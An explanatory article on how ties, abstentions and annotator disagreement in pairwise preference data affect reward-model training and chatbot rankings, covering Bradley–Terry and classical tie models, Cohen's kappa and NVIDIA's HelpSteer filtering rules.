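# Abstentions, disagreement and annotator bias in pairwise preference data

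## Pairwise comparisons, abstentions and preference models

In a pairwise comparison, a person called the annotator reads a prompt and two answers written by AI systems, and picks the better one. AI developers use these judgements to train language models towards the kind of answer that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and to rank finished models against one another.

Many pairwise comparisons produce no winner. Annotators say that the two answers are equally good, that both are useless, or that they cannot tell, and some skip the comparison. When several annotators judge the same pair, they often prefer different answers. Dataset builders must decide how to handle these cases, and they commonly discard them.

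The public website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, follows the usual procedure. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models reply side by side, and the visitor votes for one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, report about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users between April 2023 and January 2024. They chose comparisons over scores because it is hard to hold so many people to one grading standard. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, applies the same reasoning to a single annotator, who may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but may still be confident about which of two answers is safer.

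Annotators who work for AI developers often answer on a finer scale. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from early work at the AI company Anthropic. The eight-point scale has no midpoint, so an annotator who sees no difference must still favor one response. Anthropic reduced these ratings to a win or loss before training.

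### How a preference model learns from comparisons

A language model writes too many answers during training for people to judge them all, so developers train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict what annotators would choose. It takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single number, the score. It is usually a language model with its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, replaced by one that outputs the score.

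Write r_A and r_B for the scores of answers A and B. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Training then compares that prediction with the annotator's choice. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

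loss = −log P(winner beats loser)

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. Training raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the prediction error, which is 1 minus the predicted probability of the annotator's choice. The error is 0.27 when A wins and 0.73 when B wins. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores approach the values that best predict the annotators' choices.

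The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 100 to both leaves the probability at 73%, and Zhao proves that the same holds for any amount that depends only on the prompt. A preference model therefore learns which of two answers is better, but not whether either is good. If annotators are as indifferent between two excellent answers as between two useless ones, both pairs give the model the same information.

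The formula also allows only two outcomes. The chance that A wins and the chance that B wins add up to one, so "tie" and "I do not know" have no probability. A developer who receives such a reply can convert it into a form the formula accepts, leave it out, or use a tie model, which extends the formula to give ties their own probability. Evaluators face the same choice when they rank chatbots, because they use the same formula with one score per chatbot instead of one per answer. Arena's *FAQ* names Bradley–Terry as the site's rating system in 2026, and only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards it.

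### The rule of 2017

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early and influential rule for handling ties and abstentions. Annotators compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They could prefer one clip, mark the two as equally good, or say that they were unable to compare them. If an annotator preferred one clip, the researchers recorded a weight of one for that clip and zero for the other. If the clips were equally good, each received a weight of one half. The researchers left pairs that the annotator could not compare out of the database.

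When a tie is given a target of one half each, the loss is the average of the two possible losses, or 0.81 for the pair that scores 1.5 and 0.5. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, so training on a tie pulls the scores together, while an omitted comparison moves neither. In some of their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human annotator with a program that declared a tie whenever both clips earned the same number of points. They remarked that such ties still give the model a good deal of information, provided they are not too common.

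Their written instructions told annotators to click "tie" if both clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. For a task in which a robot had to keep a pendulum upright, the instructions said to expect many ties, where the pendulum had fallen in both clips, and many "can't tells", where it had swung off the side of the screen. But annotators were to prefer a clip with the pendulum upright to one with it out of sight, so missing information did not always lead to an abstention. The Atari instructions also asked annotators to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. The number of abstentions in a dataset depends partly on such instructions.

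### Replies that name no winner

An annotator who records a tie has compared the two answers and found neither better, whereas one who abstains has made no judgement. Tied answers may be equally good or equally bad. The Bradley–Terry model cannot use that distinction, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether a chatbot is fit for use. Some annotators abstain by saying that they cannot judge, and others by skipping the task. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which collects expert assessments of legal work, lets annotators click "Skip Task" when they are uncomfortable with a task, for instance because it lies outside their practice area. Skips for that reason will be most common in the fields that the available lawyers know least.

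Few interfaces record all of these replies separately. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, used pairwise comparisons to check an automatic scorer of reasoning problems. Their annotators saw the problem, the reference answer and two anonymous responses, and chose one of four labels: A, B, "Tie", or "Both bad / cannot judge". The guidelines reserve the fourth label for pairs in which both responses are wrong or malformed, and for items the annotator cannot judge reliably. This label therefore combines ties, in which the annotator firmly judges both responses wrong, with abstentions, in which the annotator cannot judge them.

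Across 1,500 pairs, 36.5% of the labels were ties and 8.3%, or about 125, were "Both bad / cannot judge". Because that label combines two answers, it is unclear how many of the 125 were abstentions. Sun and colleagues counted both ties and "Both bad / cannot judge" as half a win for each side, so an annotator who could not judge had the same effect as one who found the responses equal. The harm in this study is probably small. Annotators could see the reference answer, so they had little reason to be unable to judge, and nobody used the "Both bad / cannot judge" label on two of the six measures. On open-ended questions, which have no reference answer, the same label could include many more abstentions.

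Other interfaces blur the line between ties and abstentions in different ways. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a single "Tie" button covers both responses of comparable quality and pairs in which "neither response is clearly better", so an annotator who is unsure could easily choose it. Chatbot Arena has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", but Chiang and colleagues explain that they provide both for visitors who are unsure. The site has no button for being unsure, so some of its recorded ties may be abstentions. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) classifies ties more carefully, as "both good" or "both bad". Its three annotators chose one of these two options on between 41 and 53 of 100 items, so the treatment of ties can affect a large share of a dataset.

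Analysts can also merge replies that the interface offers as separate options, and they don't always merge them the same way. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a release of 128,287 Arena comparisons, codes a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and "both bad" as 0, the same value as a loss. In *Human level representation?*, the forum user ehalit quotes rating code that gives 0.5 to both a tie and "both bad".

The simplest way to handle an abstention is to discard it. For *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a study of automatic chatbot evaluation, two researchers labelled 400 pairs of dialogues, with "cannot tell" as the third option. The study discarded every "cannot tell" pair to keep its development and test data accurate.

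### When several annotators judge the same pair

So far each comparison has had one annotator. Many projects ask three or more, which adds a second difficulty because annotators can disagree. A comparison is agreed if all the annotators, or all but a few whom the builder discards as outliers, name the same winner, and contested if they name different winners.

The usual way to combine several annotators' labels into one is a majority vote. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) describes a typical setup, in which three annotators choose between "Example 1 wins", "Example 2 wins" and "Tie", and the most common answer becomes the label. The final label doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous or two to one. If each annotator chooses a different option, there is no majority.

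Some builders go further and remove contested pairs. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of preference models on long research reports, three annotators with doctorates ranked the reports independently and discussed any inconsistency. If they still could not agree, the builders discarded the case because each report might have its own advantages, with no clear winner. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) excludes pairs with less than 60% agreement from the main result but keeps them in the dataset for analysis. A two-to-one split would pass this threshold if agreement means the majority's share of the votes (67%), but fail if it means the share of annotator pairs who agree with each other (33%).

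A contested comparison also differs from a tie, although the Bradley–Terry model treats them alike. If half of the annotators strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the best-fitting scores are equal, just as they would be if every annotator had seen no difference. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), an evaluation of simulated questions from judges, preserves the distinction by listing raw ties, disagreements and "effective" ties in separate columns.

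To describe how far annotators agree across a whole dataset, researchers often report Cohen's kappa. The raw percentage of agreement flatters annotators, because two people who choose at random will agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each judge the same 100 comparisons, with these results:

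| | Second annotator picks A | Second annotator picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator picks A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First annotator picks B | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Two annotators agree on 70 of 100 comparisons. Each picks A 60% of the time, so if they chose independently, they would both pick A in 36% of cases and both pick B in 16%, for a chance agreement of 52%. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The result depends on how lopsided the choices are. If both annotators had picked A 80% of the time and still agreed on 70 comparisons, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would fall to 0.06.

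Published kappa values vary with the task. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.67 to 0.77, and all three annotators gave the same label to 70 of the 100 items. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* reports 0.525 for judgements of user interface design, using Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators. Sun and colleagues report 0.92, but that figure measures agreement between human labels and the automatic scorer, not among annotators, since only one person judged each pair.

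Some disagreement would remain even if all annotators had the same tastes, because people do not always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Choices of "slightly better" were so unstable that the study tested its models only on pairs in which participants had called one response "much better". Christiano and colleagues had allowed for similar inconsistency in their formula by assuming that an annotator answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted chance of a win at 95%, however wide the gap between two scores.

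Anyone who builds or relies on such data therefore needs to consider whether leaving replies out changes the result, and what to do about annotators who disagree. Leaving replies out may not change the result if the omitted comparisons resemble the ones that remain. The risk is greatest when replies are missing not at random, which means that whether a reply is missing depends on what it would have been, even after accounting for all the recorded information. Some annotators who disagree may be careless or have a habit such as order bias, a tendency to favour the answer in a particular position. Others may want something different from an answer.

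## The case for dropping abstentions and contested comparisons

Dataset builders who drop unclear annotator replies argue that these replies contain little information about which answer is better, and that a small set of clear comparisons trains a better preference model than a large set of doubtful ones. Many of them also leave out the "tie" button so that annotators have to choose and will look harder for a difference.

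The Bradley–Terry loss gives the argument some support because it depends on which answer won, not on how clearly it won. A winner picked almost at random therefore moves the scores as much as a confident choice does. Suppose two answers are equally good, the model scores them equally, and an annotator who must pick one chooses at random. The prediction error is 0.5 whichever answer wins, so training moves the scores apart in a random direction. Over thousands of such pairs these changes roughly cancel, but each one also disturbs the scores of other answers, because the same model produces them all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends excluding or downweighting replies from people who hold no opinion, since such replies carry no signal.

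### How much a weak preference is worth

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, shows how quickly preferences become harder to predict as they weaken. Annotators graded each choice from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure", and Meta tested its preference models on comparisons held back from training. The safety model predicted the annotator's choice 94.3% of the time for "significantly better", 76.3% for "better", 65.7% for "slightly better" and 55.3% for "negligibly better / unsure", where guessing would give 50%. The helpfulness model's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 54.7% over the same range. Meta argued that accuracy on the clearly different pairs matters most for improving the chatbot, and noted that annotators also agree more on those pairs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta filtered out comparisons with similar responses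 before training the preference model for Llama 3.

Low accuracy on weak preferences may mean that the labels are close to random, or that annotators see differences the model misses. Asking the same person twice helps to distinguish the two. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports the results of its three-day repeat test by strength of preference. Participants preferred the same response again in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". Restricting the paper's models to strong preferences left only 291 of the 821 usable judgements.

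A rough calculation converts these rates into amounts of information. Suppose each participant has a settled preference and reports it correctly with probability q on each occasion. The two reports then match with probability q² + (1 − q)². A rate of 73.9% implies a q of about 0.85, and 58.6% implies about 0.71. The information in a label grows roughly with the square of the distance between q and 0.5, so a slight preference is worth about a third of a strong one. This supports giving slight preferences less weight more than it supports discarding them. The calculation ignores participants who moved to "about the same", whom the study counts as having changed sides, so it probably understates both values of q.

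The test is also small, with only ten participants. If slight and strong preferences were equally stable, a gap this wide would still appear by chance about one time in six, and more often if some participants were more consistent than others.

### Why builders force a choice

Forcing a choice is meant to turn would-be ties into usable preferences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset whose annotators were not allowed to call two responses equally good. The aim was to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make annotators look more closely at small differences. The paper cites survey research by McCarty and Shrum (2000), who found that forced rankings separated people's preferences more finely than ratings did.

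The NVIDIA data offer some support. Annotators also rated each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and when two responses had the same score, the comparisons still produced an overall winner in 45.5% of cases. But the guidelines told annotators to prefer the shorter response if they considered the two otherwise tied. Some of those winners may therefore reflect the instruction, and a model trained on them will learn to favor shorter responses where people had no preference.

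Weak preferences in this dataset also show more signs of order bias than strong ones. Annotators rated the second response slightly better in 18.5% of tasks and the first slightly better in 14.8%, a ratio of 1.25. Among stronger preferences the ratio was only 1.06. Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, but that would not easily explain why the imbalance is larger among slight preferences. If order does explain it, forced choices between similar answers reflect annotators' habits as well as their preferences, which is an argument for dropping the weakest preferences after collection.

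Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *SAM Audio* (2025), a paper on isolating sounds in recordings, asked evaluators to rate two outputs and then, every time, asked which they preferred. Adding this question raised agreement and widened the gap between the two ratings by about 0.15 points on a five-point scale. The paper calls the question "forced", but the form it shows includes a "Can't decide" option, so the gain may come from asking people to compare rather than from forbidding them to abstain.

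*GenArena* (2026) found a much larger effect in an AI model that judges images. When ties were allowed, the model called a tie on nearly 40% of the pairs for which people had named a winner, and it matched the human choice on 54.9% of pairs. When it had to choose a winner, it matched on 83.9%. These figures imply that it agreed with people about nine times in ten when it chose a winner voluntarily. If those answers stayed the same when ties were not allowed, it agreed about seven times in ten on the pairs it would have called ties, which is less often but still better than chance. The test left out pairs that people had called ties, so it could not show what forcing a choice does when there is no winner. It is unclear whether people overuse ties to the same extent.

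None of this supports forcing annotators to answer when they cannot judge. Even Wang and colleagues let them skip tasks they could not rate effectively.

### How HelpSteer2-Preference turns several labels into one

The builders of HelpSteer2-Preference went further than withholding the tie button, and also removed contested comparisons. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Three to five annotators, supplied by the data-labelling company Scale AI, judged each pair independently. They chose from six labels: −3, −2 and −1 if the first response was much better, better or slightly better, and 1, 2 and 3 for the same degrees in favor of the second. There was no zero.
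2. Annotators could instead choose "neither response is valid", for pairs so bad that picking a winner was pointless, or skip the task. The builders excluded these replies. Fewer than 10% of tasks ended up with fewer than three usable labels.
3. The builders kept the three labels closest to one another and discarded the others as outliers.
4. If the highest and lowest of the three differed by more than two points, they removed the task. This took out 10% of tasks.
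5. They averaged the three labels and rounded to the nearest whole number. If the result was zero, they removed the task. This took out 22% of those that remained.

In an example from the paper, four annotators give a pair the labels −3, −1, 2 and 3. Two prefer Response 1 and two prefer Response 2. The closest three labels are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the task is dropped. If the second annotator had answered 1 instead of −1, the closest three would be 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2, and the task would enter the training set as "Response 2 is better". The first annotator's judgment that Response 1 was *much* better would be discarded as an outlier. The table adds two more cases, the first also from the paper.

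| Labels | Closest three | Spread | Rounded average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | 1 | Removed for spread |
| −3, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Kept: second response better |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | 0 | Removed as zero |
| −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | Kept: second response slightly better |

In the last two rows, a two-to-one split leads to removal, but a three-to-two split, which is closer, produces a label that looks unanimous. Whether a task is kept can therefore depend on how many annotators were assigned to it.

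Once outlier labels are gone, the two removal rules together keep only tasks on which the remaining labels all favor the same response, however strongly. Labels that favor the same response never differ by more than two points, so the spread rule removes only tasks on which annotators preferred different responses. Labels that favor different responses can pass that rule only if they are all −1 or 1, and any mixture of three such labels averages to zero after rounding, so the other rule removes the task. About 30% of tasks fail one rule or the other, which leaves 7,118.

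Wang and colleagues justify the spread rule by saying that annotators' judgements on the tasks it drops do not allow a confident estimate of the true preference. They justify the zero rule by saying that near-zero averages "may introduce noise" in training. Both reasons assume that each task has one true preference and that disagreement is error in measuring it.

NVIDIA largely kept this procedure for its next, larger dataset. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same six labels, collected them from three to five annotators, kept the three closest labels and applied the same limit on spread. They released the tasks that average to zero so other researchers can study them, but still left them out when training preference models. They also treated "neither response is valid" more strictly. The earlier dataset excluded only the individual answer, but now one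 such answer removes the whole task, even if four other annotators choose the same winner.

The HelpSteer3 data also suggest that how many comparisons are unclear depends on who supplies the annotators. The English and coding labels, collected by Scale AI, cluster around "better" in each direction, while the multilingual labels, collected by the company Translated, cluster around zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgements, although easier multilingual prompts could also explain the difference. If training is the cause, one company's annotators would pick a clear winner in some of the comparisons that another's leave at zero.

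### Why agreement rises after filtering

The rise in Cohen's kappa looks like the strongest evidence for these rules. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used a version that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so that −3 against 3 counts nine times as much as −1 against 1. Kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw labels to 0.843 after they kept the closest three labels and applied the spread rule, and to 0.878 after they removed the zeros.

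But these steps would raise kappa even if the labels meant nothing. Annotators who never read the responses and flipped a coin between −1 and 1 would have a raw kappa of about zero. If five of them judged a task, at least three would give the same label, so the closest three labels would always be identical. If three or four judged it, either three labels would match or the average would round to zero and the task would be removed. Every remaining task would show perfect agreement, so kappa would be 1.

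Real annotators do better than coin flips, as the raw figure of 0.489 shows, so filtering can make their labels more accurate. If each annotator independently picks the better response 70% of the time, three who agree are right 93% of the time. But filtering can also amplify shared habits. If each annotator has a 70% chance of picking the longer response regardless of quality, 93% of unanimous labels will favor the longer one. Kappa cannot distinguish the two cases, so 0.878 does not show that the remaining labels are more valid. Nor does it predict how well a new annotator would agree with the others on a new task from the same source, for which the raw 0.489 is a better guide.

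Comparing kappa between datasets requires similar care. Wang, Zeng and colleagues report 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, including tasks that average to zero, and compare it with 0.878 for the earlier dataset. But the 0.878 excludes the zeros. With them included, the earlier figure is 0.843, so agreement improved by more than their table shows. They attribute the high agreement partly to the filtering itself, along with stricter recruitment and quality control.

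A fairer test would use judgements that weren't used in the filtering. A builder could set aside one annotator's label for each task, filter on the others, and check whether that label matches the result more often on the tasks that pass. The memory-use repeat test is closer to this design, because the researchers sorted comparisons by the first answer and checked them against a second. It is much smaller than the NVIDIA dataset, but it gives more direct evidence about whether clear preferences are more reliable.

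### Whether cleaner labels train better models

Builders care about agreement mainly because they expect it to produce better models, and HelpSteer2-Preference is an impressive example. It has 7,118 pairs, which makes it less than a twentieth the size of Anthropic's first public preference dataset. Wang and colleagues trained a preference model on these pairs and the earlier helpfulness ratings. The model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, a standard test of such models, and ranked first among more than 140 in October 2024. They also cite earlier work that trained the same language model on different datasets. It did not exceed 60% on RewardBench's hardest chat questions when trained on any of three older, noisier datasets, including Anthropic's, but passed 80% when trained on HelpSteer2's ratings.

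These results show that a small, carefully built dataset can beat a large one, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses, annotators and guidelines, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from dropping contested comparisons. In HelpSteer3, the multilingual portion had the lowest annotator agreement (a kappa of 0.857), but the preference model trained on it was not consistently worse than the one trained on the English and coding portions. It scored higher on RM-Bench (82.4% against 79.9%) and lower on JudgeBench (69.4% against 73.7%).

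More direct tests of filtering have had mixed results. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), one filter for coherent preferences raised two models' average scores by 0.72 and 0.37 points, and a different filter lowered both. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports a win rate of 34.63% after training on pairs with a small gap in score, against 48.18% with a larger gap, but a preference model, not people, scored those pairs. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) aims to learn from disagreement and trains on the share of votes for each response, but it still discards pairs whose votes split evenly.

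### Discarding ties when comparing two chatbots

In evaluation, the case for dropping ties is statistical. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, asks how many votes an evaluator needs to detect that one chatbot is better than another. Let p be the share of decisive votes that one chatbot wins, and let the margin δ be p − 0.5. For a 90% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about

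n = 2.63 / δ²

decisive votes. A chatbot that wins 56% has a margin of 0.06 and needs 731. Halving the margin quadruples the requirement.

A tie favors neither chatbot, so discarding ties leaves only votes that show which chatbot the voter preferred. Lee calls this a best case, since a model that includes ties can only lower the average information per vote. An evaluator who has too few votes in this case will therefore have too few under any other treatment of ties. Of 34 pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, six had margins of 0.10 or less, and even in this best case the typical pair among those six needed about 506 decisive votes.

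Lee checked this by coding ties in two other ways, first as half a win for each side (the half-vote rule) and then as a loss for whichever chatbot came first in a fixed order. The margin that only a tenth of pairs fall below was 0.133 with ties discarded, 0.105 under the half-vote rule and 0.093 when ties counted as losses. Lee reports that these margins require 186, 300 and 385 votes, but the formula above gives about 149, 239 and 304. The paper's main results also give the first margin as 0.082 instead of 0.133, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the exact counts.

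Discarding ties does no harm when the aim is to decide which chatbot is better, but it has no real advantage over counting them as halves. Suppose 20% of votes are ties. If discarding them leaves a margin of 0.06, the formula gives 731 decisive votes, which means collecting about 914 votes in all. Counting ties as halves shrinks the margin to 0.048, for which the formula gives 1,141 votes. But the formula assumes that every vote is a full win or loss, and half-votes vary less. Correcting for this lowers the requirement to about 914 votes as well.

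Ties do carry information about how close two chatbots are. Lee found that they made up 11.4% of votes for the median pair, but 21.1% among pairs with margins of 0.10 or less.

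## The case for recording ties and abstentions as outcomes

Lee's finding that ties are more common between closely matched chatbots also supports recording ties. If people name no winner more often when two answers are close, those replies contain information about the gap, and a statistical model should give them their own probability. The statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper argued in 1967 that a model that doesn't allow ties fails to use all the information in "no preference" replies. Discarding ties can also bias the estimate of how far ahead the winner is, depending on why people call ties.

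### Three simple rules from consumer testing

Market researchers faced ties and abstentions long before AI developers did. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) traces his interest in the subject to tests of taste, smell and other senses, where people find it easier to judge a few samples at a time. Consumers in such tests often say they have no preference or don't know.

Baumgardner and Tatham, two market researchers, compare three common ways to handle such replies. An analyst can discard them, split them evenly between the products (the half-vote rule), or split them in proportion to the preferences of everyone else. Suppose that 100 people compare two drinks. If 48 prefer A, 32 prefer B and 20 have no preference, the three rules give these results:

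| Rule | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's share | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 48 | 32 | 60% | 1.79 |
| Half-vote | 58 | 42 | 58% | 1.60 |
| Proportional split | 60 | 40 | 60% | 2.00 |

The last column, z, is the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their total. Analysts usually call a result statistically significant if z exceeds 1.96, and only the proportional split passes. It gives A the same share as discarding the "no preference" answers does, but it treats 80 opinions as if they were 100. Baumgardner and Tatham call this rule "especially dangerous". If the drinks are equally popular and a fifth of people have no preference, splitting proportionally raises the false alarm rate of a test designed for 5% to about 8%. If half of people have no preference, the rate rises to about 17%.

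The half-vote rule makes the same test too cautious, unless the analyst allows for the fact that half-votes vary less than whole ones. Baumgardner and Tatham also dislike attributing to consumers a response that the analyst made up. They recommend keeping all three outcomes and using

z = (P_A − P_B) / √((P_A + P_B) / (n − 1))

where P_A and P_B are the shares of all n respondents who prefer each product. In the example this gives 1.78, almost the same as discarding. Recording ties therefore makes little difference to whether A has a significant lead. It matters more for estimating how large the lead is.

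Industry practice has been slow to treat "no preference" as a third outcome. Castura (2018), in *Historical Developments in the ASTM Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation*, describes how a standard guide for testing advertising claims changed between 1998 and 2016. Under the 1998 guide, an interviewer asked consumers to choose and accepted "no preference" only from those who said they had none. The 2016 guide recommends printing the option on the ballot. But under every version, analysts redistribute the "no preference" replies between the two products so that they can use a test for two outcomes.

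Consumer researchers have also found that some people don't choose a "no preference" option even when they have no reason to prefer either product. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003) gave more than 2,000 consumers pairs of samples that were meant to be identical, to see how they would respond. Brockhoff, in *Paired preference data with a no preference option*, treats it as well established that a sizable proportion of people report a preference in such tests. The proportion can depend on the type of product. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, describe using identical "placebo" pairs to identify consumers who avoid the "no preference" option, so that analysts can exclude them.

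These results show that some decisive replies contain no real preference, so discarding ties does not remove all the noise. The number of ties also does not directly measure how often people see two things as equal. A useful tie model has to allow for people who state a preference between identical products.

### Two models of how ties arise

The two classical tie models each add one parameter to the Bradley–Terry model. They are easiest to write with strengths instead of scores. If answer A has score r_A, its strength is p_A = exp(r_A), and the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B is p_A / (p_A + p_B). An answer with twice the strength of the other wins 66.7% of the time.

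Rao and Kupper began with the limits of perception. In their account, an annotator perceives the true difference in scores plus some random error, and names a winner only if the perceived difference is larger than a tie threshold. If the threshold is α, A wins when the perceived difference is above α, B wins when it is below −α, and anything in between is a tie. With the bell-shaped error distribution that underlies the Bradley–Terry model, and with t = exp(α), this gives

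P(A wins) = p_A / (p_A + t·p_B)

P(B wins) = p_B / (p_B + t·p_A)

and a tie takes the remaining probability. When t is 1 the threshold is zero and ties disappear. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, shows that the same reasoning extends to finer scales, with one threshold between "no preference" and "mild preference", another between "mild" and "moderate", and so on.

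Roger Davidson's model of 1970 starts from two requirements instead of a theory of perception. The ratio of A's wins to B's wins must equal the ratio of their strengths, however many ties there are. This is a form of the choice axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce. The probability of a tie must also be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product. Together these requirements give

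P(A wins) = p_A / (p_A + p_B + v·√(p_A·p_B))

P(tie) = v·√(p_A·p_B) / (p_A + p_B + v·√(p_A·p_B))

where a larger v means more ties and v = 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, extend it to choices among more than two items.

In both models, people can name a winner between identical products. Two equal products tie with probability (t − 1)/(t + 1) in the Rao–Kupper model and v/(v + 2) in Davidson's. A test with identical samples therefore measures the tie parameter directly. If 40% of people report no preference, t is about 2.3 and v about 1.3.

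### What each model implies about discarding ties

The models can give different answers even when the strengths and the share of ties are the same. Suppose A is twice as strong as B and 30% of comparisons are ties. A's true win share, in the Bradley–Terry sense, is 66.7%. To produce 30% ties, t must be 2 and v about 0.91.

| | A wins | B wins | Tie | A's share if ties are discarded | A's share under the half-vote rule |
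|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, t = 2 | 50.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 71.4% | 65.0% |
| Davidson, v ≈ 0.91 | 46.7% | 23.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% | 61.7% |

If people call ties as Davidson's model assumes, discarding ties gives exactly the right share, while counting each tie as half a vote for each side understates A's lead. If they call ties as Rao and Kupper assumed, discarding ties exaggerates the lead, while counting half-votes comes closer but still slightly understates it. Neither rule is safe without knowing how the ties arose. All four estimates put A ahead, so the choice affects only the size of the lead.

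The difference depends on how the annotators who called a tie would have voted if forced to choose. In the Rao–Kupper model, they perceived only a small difference, and their slight preferences are almost evenly divided. Out of 100 annotators, 30 call a tie. If those 30 followed their slight preferences, about 17 would pick A and 13 would pick B, bringing A's total to 66.7%. Discarding them removes the most evenly divided voters, so the remaining votes favor A more strongly than the full group would. In Davidson's model, Luce's axiom implies that the 30 would split two to one for A, like everyone else, so leaving them out doesn't change A's share.

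A builder could test this by asking annotators who call a tie which answer they would pick if they had to. The builder would then have to compare those picks with other annotators' votes on the same pair of answers, or on pairs with similar scores. Under either model, ties are more common on close pairs, so across a whole dataset the picks of people who call ties would split more evenly than other votes.

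The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models can both perfectly fit any result for a single pair, but they can imply different strengths. For 50 wins, 20 losses and 30 ties, the strength ratio is 2 to 1 in the Rao–Kupper model and 2.5 to 1 in Davidson's. Determining which model fits better requires data on several pairs, with the same tie parameter for all of them, and even then the difference in fit may be small.

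Agresti's reanalysis of a 1958 experiment shows how hard it can be to choose between models of ties. Thirty secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon in pairs, on a seven-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. They chose "no preference" in 43 of the 300 comparisons. Agresti fitted an extension of the Rao–Kupper model and a rival model that reduces to Davidson's when there are only three outcomes. The measure of misfit was 49.8 for the first and 48.2 for the second, and a correct model would average about 53. Both models fit well, and 300 comparisons were too few to show which was better.

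Davidson's model also helps explain why half-votes often work for ranking. Its best-fitting strengths depend on each competitor's wins plus half its ties. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that if every pair meets equally often, as in a round-robin tournament, the model therefore ranks competitors in the same order as a system that gives two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. Half-votes then give the right order, although they compress the gaps between competitors. The order is not guaranteed to be right when some pairs meet more often than others.

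*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes both models among its methods for ranking language models that attempt the same problems. Each attempt is either right or wrong, so two language models tie whenever both succeed or both fail. These ties partly reflect the difficulty of the problem, since a strong and a weak language model will usually tie on a very easy one.

Neither classical model can represent this, because each assigns the same tie probability to any two pairs with the same gap in scores. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) relaxes this assumption for sports and games by letting the chance of a draw depend on the players' average strength. A similar extension for chatbots could allow two excellent answers to tie more often than two poor ones. The classical models also use a single tie parameter for all annotators,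 although some annotators need to see a larger difference than others before they name a winner.

### Training a preference model on ties

A developer can train with a tie model by replacing the Bradley–Terry probability in the loss with the tie model's probability of the annotator's answer, so the loss for a tie is −log P(tie). Training on a tie pulls the two scores together, as it does under the half-vote rule.

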